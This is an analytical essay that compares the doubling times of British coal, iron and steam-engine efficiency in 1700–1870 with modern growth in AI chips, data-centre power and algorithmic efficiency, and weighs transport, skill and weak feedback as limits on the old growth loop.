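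Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the measured gain comes from that earlier training run.

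Models soon reach top marks on any one benchmark, after which it can no longer track progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale. Ho lists its main estimate as a 6-fold gain per year, with results for different families of models ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold. Two other methods in the paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Gains also vary by task. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a survey of earlier estimates, finds yearly gains of 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold on text prediction and general knowledge, but more than 10-fold on mathematics and coding.

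| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues | Experiments | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, trend for notable models, 2012 to 2023 | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Statistical fit | About 3 times | 8 months |
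| Whitfill and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | Capability growth less the part due to compute | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical fit on a common scale | 6 times | 5 months |
| Scher, median, 2023 to 2025 | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 times | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average, 2023 to 2025 | Lines through the most efficient models | 57 times | 2 months |

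Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. This includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Most of the other estimates capture that stage poorly. Ho finds the figure hard to explain by algorithms alone, because it implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference.

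The figure of 3 times a year is the most suitable for comparison with steam engines. Average duty describes engines in ordinary use, and the 2024 study similarly fits a general trend across many models. Scher's lines follow record-setting models, so they are closer to the best result from an engine trial.

### Old and new side by side

The table pairs each old series with its nearest AI counterpart. A year's coal is matched with the computing that the whole stock of chips can do in a year, because a ton of coal burns once while a chip works for years. Duty and algorithmic efficiency both measure how much a system gets from a fixed input. Pig iron and data-centre power both indicate how much heavy equipment an industry is building. This is the loosest match, because the iron figure is national output and the power figure is a record for a single site. The last row compares the largest common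 engines with the largest data centre.

| Old series | Doubling time | AI series | Doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal output, 1700 to 1860 | 33 years | Stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 7 months | 57 |
| Coal output, 1831 to 1854 | 22 years | Stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 7 months | 38 |
| Pig iron output, 1700s to 1850s | 21 years | Record data-centre power, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 25 |
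| Pig iron output, 1780s to 1850s | 13 years | Record data-centre power, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 16 |
| Average duty, 1769 to 1844 | 22 years | Algorithmic efficiency, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 33 |
| Average duty, 1813 to 1844 | 17 to 20 years | Algorithmic efficiency, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 26 to 30 |
| Power of a large engine, 1721 to 1770s | About 30 years | Record data-centre computing, since August 2024 | 7 months | 51 |

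On these figures, the AI quantities doubled roughly 16 to 57 times as fast as the coal and steam quantities. The duty ratios are the least certain. Estimates of the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency run from 2 to 21 months, so the long-run duty ratio could be anywhere from about 13 to 130. The coal ratios are more certain, but they would fall to 44 and 29 if chips doubled every nine months.

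Within AI hardware, measures closer to physical infrastructure, such as power and cost, grow more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar. Computing capacity at the largest site doubled in seven months and power in ten. Supercomputer performance doubled in nine months and cost in 13. In the data-centre figures, computing grew about 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so each watt delivered roughly 40 per cent more computing every year. OpenAI's fourfold growth in computing and threefold growth in power implies a gain of about a third.

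This pattern does not clearly extend to software. If software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, it is improving slightly more slowly than the chip stock has grown since 2022, while Ho's guess of 10 times would be much faster. The pattern also does not appear in the old loop, where the average engine's efficiency doubled no faster than pig iron output. Even the slowest AI measure, the cost of a leading supercomputer, doubled 12 times as fast as pig iron output did from the 1780s.

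### Limits of the comparison

Training compute, the fastest-growing AI series, is not in the table because nothing in the British figures corresponds to one company's largest project. A company can enlarge its biggest run by using a larger share of the world's chips, whereas Britain could not raise its total coal output by sending more of it to one furnace. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the chip stock 2.6-fold, a run that used 1 per cent of the world's chips would need all of them after about seven years, assuming runs stayed the same length. The chip stock is a better match for coal, though it is a worldwide figure and the coal series covers only Britain.

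The AI series are also short. The data-centre records cover little more than two years. The chip series covers about four years, though it includes about six doublings, compared with nearly five for coal between 1700 and 1860. Six doublings may be good evidence about growth driven by a repeating technical process, but four years could easily fall within a single investment boom.

New industries also tend to grow quickly from a small base, as coal-fuelled bar iron did when its output doubled about every four years. Bar iron may be a fairer comparison for specialised AI chips than the long-established coal trade, and using it reduces the ratio from 57 to about 7.

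Most of the growth in AI computing so far has come from higher spending. At average growth rates, the cost of a leading supercomputer doubled about seven times in the time its performance doubled ten times. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend, even though the companies' revenue has about tripled each year. The large cloud companies have been paying for data centres mainly with money from their existing businesses, but Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

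Human work has grown quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew 2 to 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025. In their rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so the growth in effort could account for the growth in efficiency without any contribution from AI. AI's contribution is probably increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, but nearly all of the efficiency estimates above use models from before that increase.

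## The view that construction, transport and skilled labour set the old pace

One explanation for the long doubling times in coal and iron is that each turn of the loop took a long time, even if it was profitable. A mine owner who bought a bigger engine got no extra coal until miners had dug deeper. The coal then had to reach a customer, and carrying it a dozen miles by road could double its price. Anyone who used it to make iron or engines needed founders and smiths who had spent years learning the work.

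Long building times alone are not enough to support this view, because owners in different places could sink pits at the same time. The case is stronger if money and skilled workers were also scarce, since that would have limited how many projects could run at once.

### Pits, furnaces and engines

Opening a coal pit could take from two years to nearly ten. The owners of Hetton colliery in County Durham began sinking a shaft in December 1820 and shipped their first coal in November 1822. At Monkwearmouth, on the coast nearby, workers began a much deeper shaft in 1826 and had to hold back heavy flows of water. The colliery sold no coal until 1835.

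Building a blast furnace took about as long as sinking a pit that was easy to sink. The partners in the Carron ironworks in Scotland founded the company in 1759 and lit their first furnace at the end of 1760.

Building an engine of a known design was quicker, but a buyer could wait a long time for the parts and for someone to assemble them. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) reports that Boulton and Watt, which sold Watt's engines, was so short of skilled workers that it had long delivery delays and offered no service after a sale.

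New designs took much longer. Watt needed 11 years to get from his idea to a full-size engine. The cylinder of his 1768 trial version was flimsy and fitted badly, which held him up until he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham in 1774. Henry Cort patented his methods of making wrought iron in 1783 and 1784. According to Kelly and colleagues, the Welsh ironmaster Richard Crawshay then experimented until the early 1790s before he could make iron that customers would buy in place of the old kind.

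Owners paid for most pits and furnaces with their own and their partners' savings, loans from people they knew, and profits they left in the business. Relying on these sources could have limited growth. Suppose an ironworks earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, and its output rises in proportion to that capital. If the partners reinvest all the profit, output doubles in 7.3 years. If they live on half of it, output grows by 5 per cent a year and doubles in 14.2 years, slightly longer than British pig iron output took to double from the 1780s.

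There is little direct evidence that a shortage of finance held industry back. Kelly and colleagues found that the number of banks per head in each English county in 1796 did not predict how many men later worked in textiles. The journal version, *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), also lists banks among the variables that explain little. However, a spinning mill needed less money up front than a deep colliery, and owners who relied on savings may not have needed a local bank, so the test is weak evidence about coal and iron.

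Equipment also lasted a long time, which slowed the spread of better designs. A colliery at Elsecar in Yorkshire installed a Newcomen engine in 1795, nearly 20 years after Watt's first engines, and used it for pumping until 1923. If engines last 30 years and owners replace the same number each year, a new design takes 15 years to make up half of those in use, even if every buyer chooses it from the start.

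Keeping an old engine was often sensible. Its owner had already paid for it, so a new engine had to save enough coal to cover its whole cost. A first-time buyer only had to weigh the difference in price between two designs against the difference in fuel costs. The 1841 prices of the Lancashire engine builder Benjamin Hick show how much this mattered. He sold both Watt's type of low-pressure engine and a compound engine, which used steam at higher pressure and expanded it in two cylinders in turn. The figures below are for a 40-horsepower engine in a textile mill that ran for 3,800 hours a year.

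| | Low-pressure engine | Compound engine |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per horsepower each hour | 14 pounds | 5 pounds |
| Yearly cost of engine and boiler, per horsepower | £4.05 | £4.93 |

The compound engine saved 9 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, or about 15.3 tons a year. A first-time buyer paid an extra £0.88 (17.6 shillings) a year for it.

break-even coal price for a first-time buyer = 17.6 / 15.3 = about 1.2 shillings a ton

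break-even coal price for replacing a working engine = 98.6 / 15.3 = about 6.5 shillings a ton

Hardly any coal was as cheap as 1.2 shillings a ton, so almost every new buyer should have chosen the compound engine. But household coal cost as little as 4 shillings in parts of Lancashire in 1842, and a mill owner who paid that price would have lost money by scrapping a low-pressure engine that still worked. Owners had good reason to replace their engines sooner where coal was expensive. For example, the Cornish mines, which had no coal nearby, switched to Watt's design within about 15 years.

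### Moving coal

Coal is heavy and was cheap at the pit, so transport could easily cost more than the coal itself. Allen worked out transport costs by comparing coal prices in 72 towns around 1695, 49 around 1795 and 144 places in 1842. Many of the 1695 prices come from a market newsletter, many of the 1795 prices from a survey of the poor, and the 1842 prices from the local authorities that administered poor relief. Almost all are prices of household coal, because most steam engines before 1842 pumped water at mines and burned coal from the same pit.

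For each place, he identified the mine that supplied it and measured how far the coal travelled by sea, river, canal and road. He then fitted an equation of this form to the prices at each date:

price in town = price at source + a × sea distance + b × river distance + c × canal distance + d × road distance + charges at London

The values of a, b, c and d that best fit the prices are estimates of the cost of carrying a ton one kilometre. The equations account for 86 to 97 per cent of the variation in price between places. The table gives the estimates for a journey of 100 kilometres. There were too few prices from canal towns to estimate a canal rate for 1795.

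| Shillings to carry a ton 100 km | 1695 | 1795 | 1842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| River | 4.0 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Canal | – | – | 14.3 |
| Road | 22.5 | 36.6 | 19.8 |

Around 1695, coal cost about 4.2 shillings a ton at a Midlands pit, and carting it 18 kilometres by road doubled its price. A century later it took 19 kilometres to double the price, because the price of coal and the cost of carting had risen together. By 1842 it took 39 kilometres. Towns on the coast could buy from much further away. Shipping coal the 576 kilometres from Newcastle to London added about 19 shillings a ton in 1695, while carting it the same distance by road would have added about 130. This explains why Newcastle coal sold for about 5 shillings in Newcastle and more than 50 in Hitchin, an inland town north of London.

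New transport routes could take years to build. People had mined coal in Somerset since the Middle Ages, but the hills around the coalfield made the coal too expensive to sell far away. In 1794 Parliament authorised the Kennet and Avon Canal, which would link the area to the Thames Valley, but the full canal did not open until 1810. The Stockton and Darlington Railway, which carried coal from inland pits to the River Tees, took about four and a half years from its first Act of Parliament in April 1821 to its opening in September 1825.

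England as a whole added waterways slowly. According to Kelly and colleagues, it had 1,400 miles of navigable river in 1760 and gained 2,600 miles of canal by 1830. At that pace, the network's length doubled about every 46 years.

Allen also estimated how much more efficient coal transport became by calculating what it would have cost to move the coal of 1842 with earlier methods, after adjusting for changes in wages and other input prices. The cost was £5.9 million with the methods of 1842, £13.0 million with those of 1795 and £17.0 million with those of 1695. Efficiency therefore rose by about 0.7 per cent a year from 1695 to 1842, a rate that doubles it in 97 years. From 1795 it rose by 1.7 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 42 years. Better road haulage accounted for 42 per cent of the total improvement, better shipping for 36 per cent, canals for only 16 per cent and rivers for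 the remaining 6 per cent.

These figures support the view that transport improved slowly, but distance was not the only cause of high prices. From 1770, mine owners on the Tyne and the Wear ran a cartel that restricted sales to London. Allen estimates that it added about 3.2 shillings to the price of each ton in 1795 and 6.6 shillings in 1842. Taxes at London added about 7 shillings a ton in 1795, though Parliament abolished them in 1831.

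The same mine owners used their influence in Parliament against the canals. The Grand Junction Canal linked the Midlands to the Thames near London, but its Act capped the coal it could carry to the river at 50,000 tons a year, while ships brought in more than 2 million. Canal companies with no nearby rival also charged high tolls. Many cut them sharply when railways arrived and still covered their costs, so existing canals could have carried coal more cheaply before then.

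Transport costs also affected some parts of the loop much more than others. Coal for a colliery's own pumping engine had no transport cost, and ironmasters at places such as Coalbrookdale built their furnaces beside the coal. Expensive transport mainly limited how much coal a pit could sell to households and industry elsewhere, which delayed the point at which its owner had reason to dig deeper.

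### Skills that drawings could not convey

Drawings could show an engine's shape, but only experienced workers could make the parts fit. When Watt's first business partner, John Roebuck, asked him what most hindered building engines, Watt answered that "it is always smith-work". Founders had to cast large cylinders and frames without flaws, and poor castings were the most common reason early Watt engines worked badly. Turners and fitters then finished the pistons and rods by hand. Boilermakers riveted small iron plates together and often sealed the leaks with oatmeal or dung.

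Furnace workers had similar knowledge. They had to keep a large furnace evenly hot for days with whatever coal the local pits produced, and coal varies greatly in its chemistry and ash. Millwrights, who built waterwheels and the shafts and gears that carried their power, learned from older millwrights. Economists call this tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

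Crucible steel shows how much difference skilled labour made. Benjamin Huntsman, a clockmaker, developed this way of making high-quality steel in Sheffield in 1740, and local competitors soon copied it. The French government paid for repeated attempts to copy it too, but Kelly and colleagues note that French works still could not produce good steel consistently. French engineers were strong in theory. One wrote the best engineering textbook on machinery in 1790, with a chapter on steam engines better than anything available in English.

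British engineers and craftsmen learned mainly through apprenticeship, which usually started at about 14 and lasted around seven years. This limited how quickly each new generation could be trained, but the skilled workforce could still grow quickly if each worker took on enough apprentices. In a hypothetical example, careers last 40 years, so 17.5 per cent of skilled workers retire every seven years. If one worker in three has an apprentice at any given time, the workforce grows by about 16 per cent every seven years and doubles in about 33 years. If every worker has one, it doubles in about eight years.

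A seven-year apprenticeship was therefore short enough to allow growth faster than coal or iron achieved. If skilled labour was the limit, something must have kept the number of apprentices down. The fees that families paid to masters are a more plausible cause than guild rules. Fees were lower where there were many masters, so training cost more in places that had few skilled workers to begin with. Guild rules are an unlikely cause because Kelly and colleagues find that English guilds were mostly weak or absent by the late seventeenth century and that growing trades could take on extra apprentices quickly.

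Skilled workers were certainly scarce. Boulton and Watt kept losing millwrights to firms that paid more. In 1791 Boulton asked the engineer John Rennie to lend him one man for nine days, and Rennie refused because Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best workers. Rennie also complained that the cotton trade had drawn away London's clockmakers and instrument makers. But firms found ways to need fewer experts. Boulton and Watt began making engines in a range of standard sizes, kept spare parts in stock and divided the work into narrower jobs.

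Kelly and colleagues tested whether skill decided where industry grew across the 41 counties of England. They had no full count of mechanics from the start of the Industrial Revolution, so they used the 1851 census to find mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over, most of whom would have started as apprentices in the late 1790s. They compared the share of such men born in each county with the share of men who worked in textiles there in 1831.

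Skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained about 70 per cent of the variation between counties. A county with a 10 per cent larger share of mechanics had about a 20 per cent larger share of men in textiles. Distance to coal made no clear difference. Textile mills might have attracted the mechanics rather than the other way round, so the study also estimated the effect using only the part of skill predicted by fees for watchmaking apprentices in 1750 to 1780. This estimate was slightly larger but less precise.

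The result for metalworking is more relevant to coal, steam and iron. Employment in metals in 1851 depended on distance to coal and on whether a county belonged to the old metal district around Birmingham, and the measure of mechanical skill added no explanatory power. Kelly and colleagues argue that the district's advantage was itself a form of skill, in smelting and forging, built up since at least the sixteenth century. That is plausible, but a marker for three neighbouring counties could also reflect good local coal or established customers. The study also only compares places with one another, so it cannot be used to estimate how much faster Britain as a whole would have grown with twice as many mechanics.

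### Cornish engine reports and the slow spread of high pressure

Engineers can learn faster if they see the results of engines other than their own. The monthly Cornish reports began in 1811, when mine owners started paying for them. Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, compiled them, and his family continued the work after he died in 1812. The reports listed each engine's duty, details of its design and how its crew ran it. The owners wanted good methods to spread quickly and engineers to compete. Nuvolari calls this collective invention, in which rival firms share what they learn about a common design and each improves on it.

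Average duty had hardly changed for 20 years, but it began to rise soon after the reports started. The reports probably helped, since an engineer could now compare dozens of engines each month instead of waiting to build another of his own. But Watt's patent had also expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf introduced high-pressure engines in Cornwall in the early 1810s. The mines also had an unusually strong reason to save fuel, because their coal came by sea from Wales.

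Even with monthly reports, average duty took 17 to 20 years to double. An engineer could read about a better boiler within weeks, but the mine still had to pay for it, build it and stop using the old one.

Outside Cornwall, manufacturers were much slower to adopt high-pressure steam. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, wrote in 1852 that Lancashire's engine builders had held to "timid and prejudiced traditions" for nearly 40 years. By his account, the most important changes had come only since 1848.

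Many engineers did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, to argue in the journal of the Institution of Civil Engineers that a duty above 44 million was physically impossible. The best Cornish engines had already passed 80 million by the late 1820s. A year after Palmer, Robert Armstrong, who wrote on boilers, called the Cornish claims gross exaggerations and guessed that the real figure was about 30 million.

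The East London Waterworks bought a used Cornish engine for £7,600 in 1838, only after its engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, had travelled to Cornwall to study the machines. The contract imposed a penalty if the engine's duty, the work it did per bushel of coal, averaged less than 90 million foot-pounds over 12 months. Wicksteed measured its duty at 90.8 million, compared with 40.0 million for a Boulton and Watt engine. With London coal at about 20 shillings a ton, replacing a working Watt engine paid off if the new one ran for at least 5,000 hours a year, and waterworks engines often ran day and night.

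French manufacturers adopted the new engines much sooner. Humphrey Edwards, Woolf's former partner, took the compound design to France in the 1810s, and by 1824 about 300 were in use. A French scientific journal regularly reprinted the Cornish reports. Coal in French manufacturing districts cost about 36 shillings a ton in the 1830s, so fuel savings were worth several times as much there as in Lancashire.

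News of the Cornish engines therefore reached France, and led to purchases there, decades before most Lancashire mills changed their engines. Distance and slow communication cannot explain the delay in Lancashire. One reason for it was that the uneven stroke of a Cornish pumping engine did not suit a spinning mill. Another was cheap coal. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that in 1835 a new high-pressure mill engine was worth buying only if coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, well above the Lancashire price, but he assumed very expensive boilers. At Hick's prices, the break-even point for a new engine was just over 1 shilling a ton by 1841, so distrust and habit probably explain why some mills kept buying the old type after that.

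### Why Britain's advantages complicate the argument

Britain had better transport and more skilled metalworkers than most of its rivals. England had one mile of coast for every 55 square miles of land, compared with one for every 134 in France, and Kelly and colleagues find that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper to hire in England. English craftsmen moved to France for better pay, and their numbers increased after 1815. If transport and skill were more plentiful in Britain than elsewhere, they may do more to explain why Britain led than why industrialisation took so long.

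The two explanations are compatible. Britain's transport could have been the best in Europe and still slow and expensive, and each turn of the loop could have taken years even if it was shorter there than in any other country. But a comparison with France only shows how these conditions affected who came first. To show that they held Britain back, a historian would need evidence that British growth sped up when they improved.

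That evidence is weak for transport. By Allen's estimates, coal transport became only about 31 per cent more efficient between 1695 and 1795, while British coal output grew roughly fivefold over the eighteenth century. Efficiency then rose much faster, but coal output grew only slightly faster from 1800 to 1830 than in the half-century before. Allen's method exaggerates the contrast in efficiency growth before and after 1795, because it treats coal that went by canal in 1842 as if it had all gone by wagon in 1795, although the Midlands already had many canals by then. Coal output grew faster between 1830 and 1860, as railways spread, but its growth slowed after 1860, even though the country had more railways than ever.

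Building times are also too short to explain the doubling times on their own. Pits, furnaces and railways took roughly two to ten years to build. If a full turn of the loop took five years, a 33-year doubling time means that each turn added only about 11 per cent to coal output. A ten-year turn would have added about 23 per cent. Pig iron output grew faster from the 1780s, by 31 per cent per five-year turn, but this was still well short of doubling.

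Faster construction would have helped. But at 11 per cent growth a turn, owners would have had to complete each turn in about a month for coal output to double every seven months, as the stock of AI chips has done.

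## The view that the old feedback was weak

Coal output may have grown by only about 11 per cent with each turn of the loop because the feedback between coal, steam and iron was weak. On this view, output rose mainly because Britain had more people with more money to spend, and better engines or cheaper iron added little. Faster construction would then have made hardly any difference, because there was little feedback to speed up.

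### Coal rents and the cost of digging deeper

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, conclude that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, with little help from better mining. The price of coal at the pit rose no faster than the cost of the labour and materials that went into it. Miners may have been able to reach plenty more coal at about the same cost, so that mine owners only needed customers. Or the easy seams may have run out while better technology kept the cost of deep mining down, which would mean much stronger feedback from steam to coal.

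Rents can distinguish the two. An earlier draft, Clark and Jacks's *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, uses more than 200 leases from the north-eastern coalfield, in which mine operators agreed to pay landowners for each ton they dug. The average rent in each decade was between 7 and 15 per cent of the price of coal at the pit, and no lease reached 30 per cent.

A landowner could refuse a low rent and leave the coal in the ground. Suppose coal costs 4.5 shillings a ton to dig and sells for 5, which leaves 0.5 for rent. A landowner who expects a price of 5.1 shillings next year can expect a rent of 0.6, which is 20 per cent more. Leasing now and investing the money at 4.5 per cent would earn far less, so it pays to wait. If owners of shallow coal had expected deeper coal to cost much more, enough of them would have waited that prices and rents would have risen straight away.

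Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where the cost of digging would at least quadruple within 40 years at the 1740s rate of output. In the simulation, rents started at 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42 per cent of the pithead price, but actual rents in the 1740s averaged 0.32 shillings. An alliance of producers also paid £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, closed from 1734 to 1776. They would not have had to pay the landowner to wait if he had already expected a large profit from waiting.

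The simulation assumes that landowners expected no change in technology. Owners who expected pumps and engines to keep improving might also have accepted low rents, because they would not have expected deep coal to become much more expensive. The leases also start in the 1730s, about 20 years after Newcomen's first engine, so they are better evidence that later improvements mattered little than that the engine itself mattered little.

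Clark and Jacks next estimated productivity by dividing an index of mining costs, such as wages, rent, horse fodder, timber and iron, by an index of pithead coal prices. If inputs become more expensive but coal does not, miners must be getting more coal from the same inputs.

| North-eastern mines, 1860s = 100 | Input costs | Pithead price | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1740s | 40.7 | 43.7 | 93.2 |
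| 1760s | 48.4 | 57.4 | 84.4 |
| 1860s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Their summary figure for coal mining is a productivity gain of about 10 per cent in a century, or 0.10 per cent a year. The table gives gains of 18 per cent from the 1760s and 7 per cent from the 1740s, but all of these are very small. At 0.10 per cent a year, productivity would take about 700 years to double. Productivity grew by 0.9 per cent a year in iron and steel and 3.1 per cent in cotton textiles. The coal figure is a lower bound because it assumes that the seams of the 1860s were as easy to work as those of the 1740s.

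Mining was also a small industry, averaging 1.6 per cent of national output between 1760 and 1869. Multiplying that share by 0.10 per cent gives a contribution to national productivity growth of about 0.002 per cent a year. Without that contribution, output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 per cent lower. Cotton contributed about 100 times as much.

The price of coal in London still fell substantially, because shipping became cheaper and Parliament cut taxes. In 1860s money, a ton of the best coal cost about 36 shillings in the 1740s and 21 in the 1860s. Clark and Jacks attribute the growth in demand to cheaper shipping, lower taxes, rising population and incomes, and new methods of making iron. They argue that the same expansion could have happened at any time before 1760 if the demand had existed.

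But demand from ironworks and savings from railways are both part of the coal, steam and iron loop. Feedback could therefore still have driven growth that was led by demand, depending on how much of the demand came from iron and steam.

### Steam's late contribution to productivity

Steam engines also added little to national productivity until well into the nineteenth century. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated their effect by growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. Each figure below combines the effect of more steam equipment per worker with the savings from better equipment.

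| Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The early figures are low even though engines did not spread slowly in percentage terms. From 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but the income from engines was only 0.4 per cent of national output. Multiplying the two gives 0.016 percentage points a year, which rounds to 0.02. Crafts assumed that the cost of steam power did not improve in those years, so there is no saving to add. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the income share was 1.2 per cent, which gives 0.06 points. Cheaper steam power also saved 1.2 per cent of national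 output over the 20 years, which adds another 0.06 points a year. The total of 0.12 points was six times the earlier contribution, although horsepower per worker grew only a third faster.

Engines stayed a small part of the economy for so long because water power was often cheaper. Steam did not draw level with water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Engines then made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. In a textile mill near cheap coal, a steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as better boilers made high-pressure steam worthwhile. Crafts's 2004 article dates steam's greatest effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

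Steam did not dominate growth even between 1830 and 1870, when it contributed an average of 0.29 percentage points a year. That was about a quarter of the growth in output per worker, which the national accounts Crafts uses imply was about 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. His method leaves out benefits that other industries received without paying for them, though he cites earlier research that found these negligible before 1850. Most of the great textile inventions, for example, first ran on other kinds of power.

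Crafts measures steam's effect on the whole economy rather than on coal and iron. A small group of industries could have strong feedback between them and still barely affect national output, so the links between coal, steam and iron need separate estimates.

### How much the three industries used from one another

Crafts's figures for horsepower and for the coal each type of engine burned allow a rough estimate of how much coal went into stationary engines. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, Watt's 12.5 and high-pressure engines 5. (His paper gives these figures "per year", but they only make sense per horsepower-hour.) The table assumes that every engine ran for 3,800 hours a year, like the textile mill in Hick's price comparison. The coal output figures for 1760 and 1870 are interpolated.

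| Year | Steam horsepower | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Coal burned, million tons | Share of coal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 30 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 12.5 to 30 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 5 to 12% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 11% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 5 | 17.5 | 17% |

Pumping engines often ran for longer, so the early shares could be 50% higher. The range for 1800 includes an independent estimate of one-tenth, which the energy writer Vaclav Smil quotes, according to Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Most of the remaining coal produced heat for homes and industry. *Industrial coal consumption in early modern London* (2016) found that households in London, the biggest market, burned more coal than industry did.

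Better engines therefore had little effect on the cost of coal. In the north-east, the coal that mines burned for pumping, together with the free coal they gave their workers, made up about 7 per cent of mining costs between 1740 and 1799. An engine that needed half as much fuel would have cut costs by 3.5 per cent at most. At the 1740s pithead price of 4.7 shillings a ton, that is a saving of 0.16 shillings, or 0.7 per cent of the 22.9 shillings that the best coal cost in London. In the simulation by Clark and Jacks, a 1 per cent fall in the London price raised sales by about 1.2 per cent. Doubling the efficiency of every pumping engine would have raised London sales by less than 1 per cent. This estimate leaves out seams that only a stronger pump could drain, where the gain could have been much larger.

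Cheaper iron helped the mines even less. On Clark and Jacks's weights, iron made up about 4 per cent of mining costs, half of it in everyday supplies and half in equipment. The price of bar iron halved between the 1740s and the 1860s, which would have cut the cost of coal by about 2 per cent.

The link from iron to coal was also weak at first, but it grew. If making a ton of pig iron took 10 tons of coal in 1788 and 5 tons in the 1850s, including coal for the blowing engines, ironworks used about 5 per cent of British coal in 1788 and 24 per cent in the 1850s. Those rates are assumptions, but in the 1850s Britain made about ten times as much coke iron per ton of coal mined as it had in 1788. The ironworks' share of coal must have risen unless they came to need only about a tenth as much coal per ton of iron.

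Steam engines used little of Britain's iron. Britain added an average of 750 steam horsepower a year between 1760 and 1800. If each horsepower required a ton of iron, a year's new engines used about 1 per cent of the pig iron made in 1788. On the same assumption, new engines between 1830 and 1870 used less than 3 per cent of the output of the 1840s. Even a large percentage increase in engine building would hardly have changed total demand for iron.

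### Why railways strengthened the links

A railway needed much more iron than a stationary engine. At an assumed 70 pounds a yard, the four rails in a mile of double track weigh 220 tons. Crafts puts the network at about 7,000 miles by the early 1850s, which would have required 1.5 million tons of rails. If a ton of rail took 1.35 tons of pig iron, the forge ratio that King uses for bar iron, those rails required about 2.1 million tons of pig iron. If builders had laid the whole network in the 1840s, it would have used 12 per cent of the pig iron made in that decade. The true share for first-laid track was lower because construction began earlier, but sidings, replacement rails, locomotives and exports would add to the demand.

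Railways also carried coal to new customers, and their locomotives burned it. Railway investment therefore increased demand for coal, iron and engines and also made coal cheaper to deliver. By 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 per cent of a year's national output, so their effect on the loop was far larger than that of stationary engines.

Extra demand for iron was still much too small to keep the loop growing by itself. On the assumed figures, building railways 10 per cent faster in the 1840s would have raised iron output by at most 1.2 per cent, and the extra iron would have raised coal output by about 0.3 per cent. Lower transport costs would have added to these gains.

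### Whether growth was possible without coal

Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, argues that growth would soon have stopped without coal. An economy that got its heat from wood and its power mostly from muscle had little energy, which limited how productive it could become. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives coal a similar role in explaining why Britain industrialised before China, whose coal lay far from its main centres of population. He also thinks that Britain needed great technical advances to mine its coal, the claim that Clark and Jacks dispute.

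Their own figures show how much land coal saved. English households burned about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s. An acre of managed woodland yields the energy of about 0.87 tons of coal a year, so replacing household coal alone would have taken 25 million acres, nearly as much as England's 26 million acres of farmland.

Clark and Jacks reply that England could have imported wood from the Baltic and Canada. They estimate that household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of at most 2 per cent of national output. Replacing industrial coal would have cost at least another 4 per cent, though they think ironmaking would more likely have moved abroad. They call these conclusions speculative.

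The imported wood would probably have cost more than they allow. Households used about 35 per cent of English coal in the 1860s, so the total was around 63 million tons. Forests in the countries and regions around the Baltic and in Arctic Russia now produce wood with the energy of about 80 million tons of coal a year. England would have needed nearly four-fifths of that wood to replace its coal. By 1913 Britain's annual coal output contained more than 2.5 times as much energy as all the wood from that region and eastern Canada combined. Wrigley's case is therefore very strong for growth on the scale that Britain eventually reached.

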